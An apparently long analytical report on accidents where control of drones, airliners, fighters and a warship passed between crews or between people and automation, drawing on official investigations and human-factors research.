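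The new pilot had 147 hours on the Predator and usually spent the first 15 to 30 minutes of a shift reading messages and checking systems. Both new crew members were also watching the storms to the east. The outgoing crew had stayed in the room because the mission was urgent, so four qualified people were present. About 30 seconds before impact, the pilot began a 180-degree turn on autopilot, believing an immediate climb would take several keystrokes. In fact, a button and a trigger on the control stick would have disengaged the autopilot. The aircraft had turned 58 degrees when it hit a mountain nearly 17,000 feet high at 09:18:41.

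The crews had also passed along a second hazard without noticing it. The emergency mission for a lost link was still set to 9,000 feet. Both pilots had reviewed or updated that mission during the flight but left the altitude unchanged. A lost link would probably have destroyed the aircraft even if the new pilot had climbed in time.

### What the new holder did not receive

| Crash | Transfer | What was wrong or missing | Delay before it took effect |
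|---|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | One console to another | Fuel lever position | None |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | Outgoing crew to relief crew | Awareness of high terrain | About 13 minutes |
| Nevada, 2012 | Launch crew to mission crew | Throttle calibration | 59 minutes |
| Central Command area, 2015 | Mission crew to alternate landing crew | Throttle calibration | None |
| Nevada range, 2016 | Launch crew to mission crew | Stored minimum altitude | 68 seconds |

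The new pilots knew who had control but misjudged what the aircraft would do next. A formal model that represents only who has control would show no error in any of the five transfers at the moment of the switch.

The delays also make it less useful to check the aircraft's response, the last step in an ordinary handoff. In 2012 the aircraft would have passed this check as long as altitude hold was on, and in 2016 it would have passed because the stored altitude was still in the ground station. At Nogales and in the Central Command area, the check would have come too late to prevent the upset.

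Comparing lever positions before the switch would have prevented the Nogales shutdown. It would not have reliably caught the 2012 fault, because a correctly placed throttle was sending the wrong signal. To catch that fault, the crew would have needed to move the throttle through its full range and check the command at each point. The check that both pilots skipped or did not finish was meant to do this. Preventing the 2016 crash would have required comparing stored values, and preventing the one in Afghanistan would have required comparing the planned altitude with the map.

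### Crew error or console design

The official findings put most of the blame on individuals. The NTSB named two probable causes at Nogales: the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor who was supposed to be in the station. It treated the recurring console failures, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. The board for Afghanistan found pilot error. The 2016 board blamed the pilot for putting the handoff checklist ahead of flying and for missing the stall warnings. The 2012 board faulted the calibration, the pilot's skipped checklist and the pilot's handling of the aircraft. It described the weak reverse-thrust display in detail but did not list it as a cause. US law bars using an Air Force board's opinion on cause as evidence in civil or criminal proceedings, so these findings do not settle anyone's liability.

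*Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, by Carrigan, Long and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, places a different emphasis on the causes of the Nogales crash. It sorts them into four levels, from the operators' own acts up to the organisations behind them. It classes the pilot's error as mode confusion and attributes it largely to the design of the lever, made worse by poor training and oversight. The pilot had 27 hours on the Predator B and 519 on the earlier Predator A, which has no such lever to match during a handoff. Five of the 32 required training events were incomplete. A trainee government representative had nevertheless approved the pilot verbally, on condition that an instructor was present.

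Carrigan and colleagues also found a flaw in the backup systems. The aircraft could restart its own engine, but only while connected to a satellite. When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched off its satellite equipment to save its battery, so it could no longer restart the engine itself.

The two accounts are more alike than the researchers suggest. The researchers criticised the NTSB for concentrating on operators' errors, but the NTSB warned in its letter that giving one lever two functions could cause a shutdown, and its first recommendation was to change the design. The NTSB also criticised the border agency for not requiring a full safety assessment from the manufacturer.

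The best evidence for the design explanation is that different people made the same mistakes. In July 2004, the engine of a similar General Atomics aircraft operated by the U.S. Coast Guard had shut down after its crew switched positions, but the crew restarted it. The wrongly calibrated throttles of 2012 and 2015 were also in different stations with different crews. Retraining the pilot after each accident would have left the same design problem in place for other pilots.

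Poor design explains only part of the 2016 crash. The menu transmitted an altitude of nine thousand feet when the user changed a heading, which set off the climb. But the pilot identified the cause within 34 seconds, with 54 seconds left before impact, and the crew had visual and audible stall warnings. In Afghanistan, two displays in the station showed the aircraft's position and the height of the terrain. Better design could have made those crews' mistakes less likely, but they would still have needed to watch the aircraft during a handoff.

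### What changed afterwards

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations after Nogales, 17 of them to Customs and Border Protection. Several would make a transfer between consoles safer or easier to recover from:

- modify the aircraft system so that crews cannot shut down the engine inadvertently;
- give engine failures and console lockups distinct warnings, ranked by urgency;
- find and correct the cause of the lockups, of which there had been nine in three months, including two on the day of the crash before takeoff;
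- make sure pilots are proficient in emergency procedures, and keep a backup pilot or equivalent readily available;
- provide a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link;
- record conversations between pilots, air traffic controllers and supporting staff.

The others covered matters such as spare parts, maintenance, lost-link routes and keeping the aircraft visible to air traffic control after an engine failure. By October 2007 the agency had reviewed its programme and introduced new procedures and training. A proposed lockout, the one Carrigan and colleagues wanted, would block any transfer between consoles whose levers did not match. The NTSB could not assess it at the time because the agency and General Atomics had not released the design details.

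The 2012 board examined "hot-cocking", the practice of setting up a station in advance for another crew. It found no instructions that applied to all MQ-9 units, although some squadrons had their own. It also watched an experienced crew complete the whole preflight in 13 minutes, not including mission display setup, so delegating it may save only a modest amount of time. The Air Force's 2023 rule formally addresses the gap by making the gaining pilot in command responsible for every checklist item, but it still relies on a pilot to find the error. In November 2015, almost three years after the 2012 crash, another wrongly calibrated station took control of an MQ-9.

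### Similar crashes since 2020

Mismatched levers have continued to destroy aircraft, including when control passes between a pilot and the aircraft's software. On 22 August 2023, an MQ-9 touched down normally at Kanoya Air Base in Japan, and the pilot pulled the throttle back to ground idle. Three seconds after touchdown, the aircraft lost its uplink. Its lost-link program then applied full power and made the aircraft take off again, as designed. The crew could see that the aircraft was going around but did not know that the program was flying it.

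Six seconds after liftoff the link returned, and control automatically went back to the pilot, whose throttle was still at idle. The engine dropped to idle, and the aircraft stalled four seconds later and crashed. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the Kanoya crash attributes it to the lost uplink and the crew's failure to follow the go-around procedure. Standard practice was to push the throttle forward to match the program's setting, or to turn off the ground transmitter so that control could not return unexpectedly.

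An MQ-9 crashed after takeoff in Africa on 11 February 2024. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*, the pilot started an automatic takeoff but did not move the throttle to the 100 percent the checklist required. When control passed from the automatic system to the pilot, at a lower altitude than intended, thrust fell. Using a simulator, the investigation board found that the right response within 18 seconds would probably have prevented the crash, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa*. The board criticised the pilot for making an emergency radio call before analysing the problem.

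A console lockup also preceded the loss of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in North Dakota on 6 August 2021. The aircraft headed home on a stored route. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, it did not descend as planned because the mission pilot had not cut the station's link in time. The landing crew took over from the mission crew and failed to notice that the aircraft was 4,000 feet too high at the start of its final approach, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*. The drone overshot the base and crashed nearly seven miles away.

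Many recent losses have had causes other than handoffs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* attributes a September 2023 crash to an inexperienced pilot's errors and an overbearing supervisor. In August 2025 a damaged wire in the fuel system stopped an MQ-9's engine, according to Task & Purpose.

### How many handoffs go well

Calculating a failure rate from these crashes would require a count of all handoffs over the same years. The Afghanistan flight alone had at least three in a little over five hours, from the launch crew to a first mission crew, then to a second and a third. The board examined only the last in detail. An MQ-9 that crashed into the Mediterranean in December 2024 had passed from its launch crew to a crew in Missouri shortly after takeoff. The summary of the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* covers that handoff in part of one sentence.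 Task & Purpose reported that investigators found no crew error in the loss. Accident reports usually mention an uneventful handoff only if the aircraft later crashes for another reason.

General accident rates don't measure how often handoffs fail. Carrigan and colleagues cited mishap rates for uncrewed aircraft that were 30 to 300 times those of general aviation, but the figure is old and covers whole flights. To calculate a rate for handoffs, researchers would need to divide the number of accidents in that phase by the number of transfers. They should also count mistakes that crews corrected. The Coast Guard's 2004 engine shutdown would then count as a handoff failure, even though the aircraft survived.

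The reports also contain little reliable information about what the crews said and understood. The station at Nogales did not record conversations, the sensor operators in the Afghanistan case disagreed about what was said, and the alternate crew in the 2015 case never gave an interview. The aircraft data are more complete, because Predator stations record them throughout every flight, whether or not it ends in a crash. An air force could search these logs for changes of control, and for lever or altitude mismatches in the minutes around them, to begin estimating how often crews catch the errors that destroyed these aircraft.

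## Accidents and simulator tests in which pilots and automation fought over the controls

The crews in the five drone crashes knew who had control. Who has control is less clear in a force fight, in which the pilot and the automation give opposing commands that would each make sense alone. The danger usually builds unnoticed, because the opposing commands can cancel each other for a while and leave the aircraft flying normally.

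### How the imbalance builds up

Two surfaces on an airliner's tail control its pitch, the angle of its nose. The elevator, a hinged flap, responds immediately to the pilot's control column. The stabiliser, the larger horizontal surface in front of it, moves slowly but has a stronger effect. Pilots and autopilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabiliser so that nobody has to hold the column to keep the nose steady. On some aircraft, the autopilot can move the stabiliser while a pilot is using the column to move the elevator.

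If the pilot and the autopilot are aiming for different flight paths, the autopilot corrects for the gap between its target and the actual path, treating the pilot's push on the controls as a disturbance, like a gust. The pilot feels the nose rising and pushes harder. Many controllers also use integral action, which keeps increasing the correction for as long as an error lasts, even if the error stays the same size. This works well against a steady disturbance such as an uneven load, but it does harm when a pilot is deliberately keeping the error from closing.

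An example with invented figures shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the autopilot's target is 10 degrees more nose-up than the pilot's, and the stabiliser moves 0.04 degrees per second for each degree of error. One degree of stabiliser has the same effect as two degrees of elevator, and the elevator can move 15 degrees. If the pilot holds the nose exactly level, then after t seconds:

stabiliser movement = 0.04 × 10 × t = 0.4t degrees

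elevator needed to cancel it = 2 × 0.4t = 0.8t degrees

| Time (seconds) | Stabiliser, nose-up | Elevator, nose-down | Movement of the nose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2° | 4° | None |
| 10 | 4° | 8° | None |
| 15 | 6° | 12° | None |
| 18.75 | 7.5° | 15° (limit) | About to rise |

If the pilot lets go after 10 seconds, nothing opposes a nose-up effect equal to that of 8 degrees of elevator. Switching the autopilot off then doesn't remove the effect, because the stabiliser stays where it is. Trimming it back at the same rate would take the pilot another 10 seconds.

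### Nagoya, 1994

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, traces the accident through its last 100 seconds (times in UTC):

- 11:14:05. The first officer, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggers the "go lever". This selects go-around mode, for climbing away from an abandoned landing. Thrust increases and the aircraft levels off. The captain says to disengage the mode, and twice warns that it is still active.
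- 11:14:18. The crew engages both autopilots with go-around mode still on. The cockpit recording contains no clear announcement of this. Over about 18 seconds, the stabiliser moves from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The first officer keeps pushing the nose down to return to the landing path, as the captain has instructed.
- About 11:14:48. The autopilots are off again, but the stabiliser remains at 12.3 degrees.
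- 11:15:02. The captain takes over at about 510 feet. The elevator is close to its nose-down limit.
- 11:15:11. The thrust levers move sharply forward and the aircraft climbs steeply, losing speed.
- 11:15:31. The nose drops at about 1,730 feet.
- 11:15:45. The aircraft hits the ground.

The stabiliser moved at an average of 0.39 degrees per second, almost the rate in the invented example. The captain took control about 14 seconds after the autopilots had stopped, so the force fight was over, but its effect remained. As in the drone crashes, the captain took over an aircraft whose state nobody had described.

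Another automatic function, a stall protection called alpha floor, made recovery harder. It activated as the angle between the wings and the airflow increased, and produced a strong nose-up effect that the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission judged incompatible with the stabiliser's position. Nothing in the cockpit directly warned the crew that the aircraft was badly out of trim, or that a pilot and an autopilot were making opposing inputs.

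After an incident in 1985, Airbus introduced a partial remedy, a function that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force to the control wheel. The Nagoya aircraft had this function, but it did not work in go-around mode, or in landing mode below 400 feet. Two more incidents followed, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both after a change to go-around mode. In June 1993 Airbus offered a modification that extended the function to go-around mode above 400 feet, and classed it as "recommended" rather than "mandatory". China Airlines planned to install it when its flight computers next needed repair, but none needed repair in the ten months before the crash.

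The commission believed the modification would have disconnected the autopilots and prevented the severe imbalance. Its 12 causal factors also included crew errors, such as continuing to push against strong resistance and taking over too late. The captain had correctly identified the active mode, but the crew apparently did not understand how to leave it or what pushing against it would do, and the commission found the manufacturer's manual unclear on both points. According to French and Taiwanese participants in the investigation, the simulator in which the captain had trained did not reproduce an override of the autopilot in go-around mode.

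After the crash, French authorities gave operators 24 months to install the modification, and American authorities gave them 60 days. The NTSB wanted a more general solution. It recommended that a specified pilot input should disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode, and that pilots should get a noticeable alert whenever the stabiliser moved, whatever had commanded it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

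The autopilot was off when software called MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. It used one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave false readings.

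MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches. Pulling back on the column, which had stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

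The Lion Air captain kept the aircraft level by countering MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer. Indonesia's investigators found that the captain had not explained how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed for shorter periods, which did not keep the aircraft level, and it dived into the sea.

The handoff from the aircraft's previous crew had also failed. On the previous flight, that crew had regained control by turning off electric trim with two cutout switches. Their maintenance log entry did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how serious the fault was or how the previous crew had dealt with it.

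The Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches but, as at Nagoya, stopping the automation left the stabiliser where the automation had moved it. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, which made the manual trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The crew appears to have turned electric trim back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and moves the stabiliser only once for each high reading. It also limits the movement so that a pilot can always counter it with the column alone. This limit addresses the force fight most directly, because the crew can still counter the software if the other safeguards fail.

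### The F-35A at Eglin, 2020

In the F-35A fighter, a computer moves the control surfaces, using the pilot's stick as one of its inputs. The pilot therefore cannot end a conflict with the computer by disconnecting an autopilot or pushing harder on the stick.

On the night of 19 May 2020, an F-35A touched down at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida at 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast. The pilot had not turned off a function that holds a set speed. The aircraft bounced and began to pitch up and down, and the pilot's stick movements fell out of step with its motion. The pilot pulled the stick back and selected full afterburner, apparently to take off again, but the tail surfaces stayed in a nose-down position. The pilot ejected, and the crash destroyed the aircraft, worth about $176 million.

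The U.S. Air Force's investigation board found that the causes were excessive landing speed and tail surfaces that conflicted with the pilot's commands. Tiredness, a misaligned helmet display and gaps in the pilot's knowledge of the flight-control logic contributed. The board also found that the F-35 simulator did not accurately reproduce the aircraft's behaviour in this situation, so pilots could not have learned about it there.

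The pilot made the speed error, and a landing at the correct speed would almost certainly have been uneventful. But after the bounce the pilot reasonably tried to go around, and the aircraft did not respond. The flight-control software can also act on false information about the aircraft's situation, as it did before the later loss of an F-35A in Alaska.

### Operators in conflict with a ground robot

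In each of these accidents, an outsider can identify an action that might have ended the conflict, and experiments help to explain why people in such conflicts often don't. *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, by Dehais, Causse and Tremblay, describes earlier simulator studies in which operators who came into conflict with a mission system gave the conflict almost all their attention. Crews can keep trying to resolve a minor disagreement with the automation, despite audible warnings, when they could simply switch to a more direct way of flying.

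The researchers reproduced this problem with a remotely supervised ground robot. While the operator was absorbed in examining a target, a low battery made the robot start returning to base. An operator who missed the battery warning would see only a robot driving away from its task, and might keep trying to steer it back. Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012) also studied such conflicts with physiological measurements in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*.

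Because more alarms might not help someone who is already ignoring one, Dehais and colleagues tried removing information instead. Their countermeasure briefly replaced the display the operator was concentrating on with information about the real problem. They concluded that this was an efficient way to reduce excessive focus in the robot task.

The result supports changing the display during a conflict, but using the method in an aircraft would be harder. The robot's designers knew in advance which conflict would occur and which message would resolve it. A system in service would have to detect the conflict on its own, and a false detection could blank the picture while an operator was tracking a target or avoiding an obstacle. The countermeasure also redirects the operator's attention but leaves the opposing commands in place, so on an aircraft like the one at Nagoya, the stabiliser would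 keep moving while the pilot read the message.

In some conflicts, operators get too few cues to notice the problem. In the autopilot experiment by Pizziol and colleagues described earlier, most pilots never detected that the aircraft was climbing when it should have levelled off. A countermeasure for excessive focus would have to explain what the automation was doing as well as redirect the pilot's gaze.

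### Disconnecting when the pilot pushes

A common solution is to disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushes or pulls the controls hard enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) updated the requirements for new airliner designs and significant changes to existing ones. FlightGlobal reported that the agency was also concerned about four business-jet incidents that involved autopilot disconnection or improper pilot procedures and could easily have become accidents.

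The rule is section 25.1329 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. As set out in the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, it includes these requirements:

- The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it.
- Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers against the automatic throttle without excessive force, and doing so may not create a potential hazard.
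- Each pilot must have a quick-disconnect control for the autopilot on the control wheel or its equivalent.
- When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must promptly receive a visual and an audible warning that differ from every other warning in the cockpit.
- In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor disturbance to the flight path.
- The system must show its current mode, and the position of a selector switch is not enough.

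The rule does not require that force disconnect the autopilot, and the FAA's guidance accepts two kinds of design. In the first, the autopilot disconnects when a pilot applies a "significant" force, one consistent with trying to overpower it. On some aircraft this is 25 pounds outside the approach phase, and higher forces are acceptable for some approaches, landings and go-arounds. In the second, the autopilot stays engaged, but neither a sustained push nor a sudden release may create a hazard. Designers may reduce some of the risk with an alert and a crew procedure.

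If the threshold is too low, a pilot climbing into the seat could disconnect the autopilot by bumping the column, but if it is too high, a pilot can push for a long time just below it while the trim runs the other way. Pilots sometimes apply a small, steady force to "assist" an autopilot through a manoeuvre, without intending to take over. The FAA therefore advises that automatic trim should not run against a sustained push if this would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disengages. Trim designed this way would have addressed the stored imbalance at Nagoya even if the autopilots had stayed on.

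If pilots can disconnect the automation by applying force to the controls, they may also do so without realising it. On Aeroflot flight 593, which crashed a month before the Nagoya accident, pressure on the control wheel disconnected only part of the autopilot. A loud and distinct warning reduces this risk, unless another alarm suppresses the warning.

The standard for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), has a different emphasis, requiring that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot. Overpowering an autopilot doesn't disconnect it, however. The Nagoya crew could overpower the autopilot's effect for a time, and the imbalance grew because they did so.

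Neither approach would have fit the 737 MAX well. MCAS was not part of the autopilot and worked only when the autopilot was off, so pilots had no engaged autopilot to disconnect by pushing on the controls. A test based on effects would be broader. It would check whether a pilot can still control the aircraft after opposing the software for 30 seconds and then letting go, whatever the software is called.

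### Giving one side priority

A designer can instead decide in advance whether the pilot or the automation prevails. Giving the pilot priority works if the pilot is conscious, has correct information and has enough time. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is for cases where at least one of these conditions is not met, such as when a pilot blacks out in a hard turn or loses track of the ground.

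The system continuously predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the aircraft is about to reach the last point at which a recovery would clear the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. Its developers ranked their requirements: first do no harm, then do not impede the pilot, then avoid collisions. Collision avoidance came third because pilots would have switched off a system that interrupted their normal low-level flying.

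The machine has priority by default, but the pilot can cancel a recovery by deliberately holding down a paddle switch on the control stick. An unconscious pilot cannot press the switch, and a startled pilot pulling on the stick is unlikely to press it by accident.

The US Air Force began to use the system on F-16s in late 2014. By mid-2019 its developers credited it with saving eight pilots in seven incidents. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn and the aircraft dived at more than 600 knots. The system began to recover the aircraft at about 8,800 feet, and the student was awake again by the time it levelled off. Such saves are easier to verify than most safety claims because the flight data show where the aircraft was heading. A full assessment would also count crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that were unnecessary.

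MCAS and the F-16 system both took control to protect an aircraft, but they differed in ways that affect the risk of a force fight. The F-16 system makes one brief recovery towards a goal the pilot almost always shares, and pilots train with it and know how to cancel it. MCAS repeated its command indefinitely because of one faulty sensor, and the first crew to die fighting it had never heard of it. Priority for the machine is much easier to justify when its interventions are rare and short and waiting for the pilot would be fatal.

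### Blending the two commands

A third approach is to add the human's and the machine's commands together and shift the balance gradually. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, used this method on a five-metre experimental ferry in a Norwegian harbour. When the ferry met something unfamiliar, an AI model that interprets images chose a cautious manoeuvre, which the ferry carried out until an operator on shore took over with a joystick. The combined command was:

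τ_d = (1 − α)τ_m + (0.5 + 0.5α)τ_h

Here τ_m is the machine's command, τ_h is the human's, and α rises from 0 to 1 over a set transition time while the operator is moving the joystick. The joystick command has a minimum weight of 50 percent, which the researchers describe as guaranteeing the human at least 50 percent authority. But the machine's command starts with a weight of 100 percent, so at first the human has only a third of the combined weight. The table shows what happens if the human and the machine push equally hard in opposite directions.

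| α | Machine's weight | Human's weight | Net command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 in the machine's direction |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 in the human's direction |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 in the human's direction |

For the first third of the transition, the ferry would still push in the direction the operator was trying to avoid, though less strongly. In a three-second transition, that would last one second. This hardly matters at the ferry's speed of 1 knot, but it could matter a lot on a fast vehicle. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft international code for autonomous ships, which the researchers set out to follow and which requires that an operator be able to take control immediately.

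Unlike a fixed mixture of commands, the blend ends the conflict, because the machine's weight falls to zero. It also avoids a sudden jolt. But when the operator stops using the joystick, α falls back to 0 after a delay and the machine regains control. The designers wanted this in case the radio link failed partway through a takeover. An operator who centred the joystick to let the ferry drift could therefore return control to the machine without intending to.

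Five people tried the system on the water. Two had boating experience, but none had driven a boat remotely. All five supervised the ferry from a control room as it approached a buoy with a diver's flag, then took over and docked it safely. The researchers triggered the alert by hand, and the AI model took about 30 seconds to choose a manoeuvre.

The participants found the AI's written explanations too long to read while acting, and they split their attention between the map and the camera view. Christensen and colleagues concluded that the screen should always show who has authority and clearly announce each change. This is particularly important when control is blended, because the person and the automation share authority for part of every takeover. The trial did not compare the blend with a simple switch, and the operators had no reason to oppose the ferry's cautious manoeuvre for long.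 The trial showed that people could take over smoothly from automation that was moving slowly and sensibly, which is much easier than what the crew faced at Nagoya.

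## Accident reports on control that changed hands unnoticed

In a force fight, a pilot can usually feel something pushing back. In other accidents there was nothing to feel, and the crew went on working as though nothing had changed. These accidents take three forms:

- Automation lets go of part of a vehicle, or changes mode, without the crew noticing.
- Control passes to another station or to a stored program, and the people involved have different ideas of where it has gone or what will happen next.
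- A vehicle obeys a command that nobody meant to give.

### Automation that let go or changed mode

Aeroflot flight 593, an Airbus A310, crashed in Siberia in March 1994, killing all 75 people on board. The relief captain had let his teenage son sit in the captain's seat and turn the control wheel while the autopilot flew. The boy held the wheel against the autopilot for about 30 seconds. This disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons, the wing surfaces that make an aircraft roll, but left its other functions engaged.

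No alarm sounded when the autopilot partially disconnected, and the boy was the first to say the aircraft was turning. By the time the pilots understood that nothing was holding the wings level, the aircraft had banked too steeply to maintain altitude. They pulled out of the first dive but stalled again. A light showing that the autopilot was on would have been accurate for most of this time but would have misled them.

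An F-35A fighter crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska on 28 January 2025 after its software changed modes in the air. Water in the landing gear's hydraulic fluid had frozen and left the nose wheel turned to one side. The pilot spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and twice touched the runway and took off again to try to straighten the wheel. After the second attempt, ice kept the main landing-gear struts from extending fully. Their sensors indicated the aircraft was on the ground, so the flight-control computer switched to its control laws for ground operation. The pilot could no longer control the aircraft and ejected.

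Lockheed Martin had described the sensor problem in a maintenance newsletter nine months earlier. U.S. Air Force investigators thought that if the people on the call had consulted it, they would probably have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection. The pilot needed that warning before the second touch-and-go, because by the time of any later alert the aircraft would already have been in a mode in which it could not fly.

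### A drone that "landed" at 325 feet

Britain's Watchkeeper drones crashed in 2014 and 2015 after similar errors. Crews control a Watchkeeper only by sending commands to its on-board computer, which flies the aircraft and must also detect when the wheels have touched the runway. A prototype detected touchdown with a mechanical switch on its main landing gear. The contractor, Thales, preferred software because such switches had failed on an earlier drone and rough airstrips could damage them.

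The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official investigation of the second crash, sets out the landing logic:

1. The computer opens a "ground touch" window when laser altimeters under the fuselage read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second.
2. While the window is open, it registers a touchdown if a − q is greater than 7 for a tenth of a second. Here a measures how far the aircraft's acceleration departs from that of steady flight, in metres per second squared, and q is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second.
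3. If the aircraft seems to have bounced, the computer waits for a to reach about 1 before setting the aircraft's state to "on ground".
4. If the aircraft is not rolling freely within 2.8 seconds of the first low altimeter reading, the computer abandons the landing.
5. At 7 metres above the runway, it begins to level off. Once the state is "on ground", it lowers the nose to press the front wheel onto the runway.

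A real touchdown jolts the aircraft upwards and drops its nose, so a goes up and q becomes negative. But the test uses only the difference between them, so an aircraft would pass with no jolt (a = 0) if its nose were falling faster than 7 degrees per second.

On 2 November 2015 the drone WK006 returned to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England, in thick fog. As it joined the final approach more than 300 feet up, the computer switched on the laser altimeters, which read less than a metre because cloud just below reflected their light. On the first approach the 2.8-second limit expired and the aircraft climbed away. The crew sent the landing command again, expecting the aircraft to rejoin the approach, but it turned towards the start of the landing route, and six seconds later they aborted manually. On the second approach the limit expired again and the aircraft climbed away.

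As their reference cards advised in cloud, the crew had already overridden the ground-proximity check, which would otherwise have stopped the landing. After the second failure they consulted the officer who had authorised the flight and selected Master Override, which cancels every automatic abort. That setting was recommended for landings where another circuit would put lives at greater risk. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and flown for less than five.

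The third approach went as follows (times in UTC):

- 15:49:46. At 362 feet, the altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the ground touch window opens.
- 15:49:47. The computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce.
- 15:49:48. The time limit expires, but Master Override prevents an abort.
- 15:49:49. At 325 feet, the computer sets the aircraft's state to "on ground".
- 15:50:25. At 136 feet, the altimeters read 0.58 and 1.61 metres. The computer disqualifies both, but keeps the "on ground" state that it had reached with their help.
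- 15:50:46. At about 7 metres, the computer starts to level off. Because the state is already "on ground", it moves straight to the next step and pushes the nose down.
- 15:50:48. The aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose-down, just over 100 metres short of its touchdown point.

For 57 seconds, the aircraft flew an ordinary approach while its computer registered it as on the ground. Master Override did not disable the crew's own abort button, and any abort resets the state to "in air", so pressing the button at almost any point in that time would probably have saved the aircraft.

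The crew had some evidence of the problem. "Air jump" appeared briefly on their displays during the second and third approaches, and the inquiry concluded that this meant the computer had registered a touchdown. They also saw a "land status timeout" caution on all three approaches. But a pilot would need detailed knowledge of the landing logic to work out from either phrase that the computer had registered a landing at more than 300 feet.

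The evidence for this sequence is strong because the computer logged its state many times a second. Elbit Systems wrote the first analysis of the failure and, as the aircraft's supplier, had an obvious interest in the result. The inquiry panel checked that analysis against the recorded data and the software specification.

On 16 October 2014, WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport with Master Override selected. FlightGlobal reported that the crew had selected it because they worried that a wet runway would disrupt the laser altimeters and cause an unwanted abort. In turbulent air, the computer registered a touchdown while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up, and it pushed the nose down. The system indicated to the crew that the aircraft had landed, and they learned of the accident from a "crash" call on the control tower's frequency.

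With Master Override on, a late disagreement between the altimeters makes the computer open the ground touch window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. This is consistent with a false touchdown at 10 to 15 feet. The army resumed flying in March 2015, and investigators were still investigating the first crash when WK006 was lost.

In the crash of WK050 on 13 June 2018, the computer made the opposite error. Forces News (2019) reports that the drone landed beyond its planned touchdown point at Aberporth in Wales, but the computer did not register the landing. Near the end of the runway, the drone aborted the landing, applied power and climbed. The pilot cut the engine at a height of 12 metres, and the drone glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, 900 metres beyond its intended landing point.

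The pilot therefore shut down the engine of an aircraft that was climbing away under automatic control. Cutting the engine makes sense if a drone is about to run off the runway, but a drone that has just taken off has very little height in which to glide. If the pilot believed the drone was still on the ground, this was a mode error. The MQ-9 crew at Kanoya in 2023 also misunderstood an automatic go-around.

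### Control that moved without a shared picture

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic. The helmsman was having trouble steering while adjusting the speed, so the captain ordered a sailor at the neighbouring console, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. Steering also moved to the lee helm, but neither sailor realised it. The helmsman reported a loss of steering. The steering itself still worked, but there was a control gap because the sailor at the lee helm did not know that console could turn the ship.

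When control transferred, the rudder moved to center. The ship had needed slight right rudder to hold a straight course, so it began to turn left. The two throttles were not linked, so the lee helmsman then slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which tightened the turn. About three minutes after the transfer, the destroyer collided with the tanker Alnic MC, killing ten sailors.

The NTSB found that the steering system was in a backup mode, in which one station could take control without the other's agreement. It identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also concluded that the design of the touchscreen controls had made the errors more likely. Some of the sailors on watch had come from another ship with different steering controls. The Navy later decided to return to physical throttles.

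Before an MQ-9 was lost on 3 September 2023, its crew expected control to pass to the aircraft's own program. They had misjudged the aircraft's condition and left the program without useful instructions. The crew, in Ohio, was flying the aircraft back to its launch and recovery element in Africa when the starter-generator, one of its two power sources, failed. The pilot correctly identified the faulty part but calculated the remaining flying time as if both sources had failed. The other source could have powered the flight-critical electronics all the way back.

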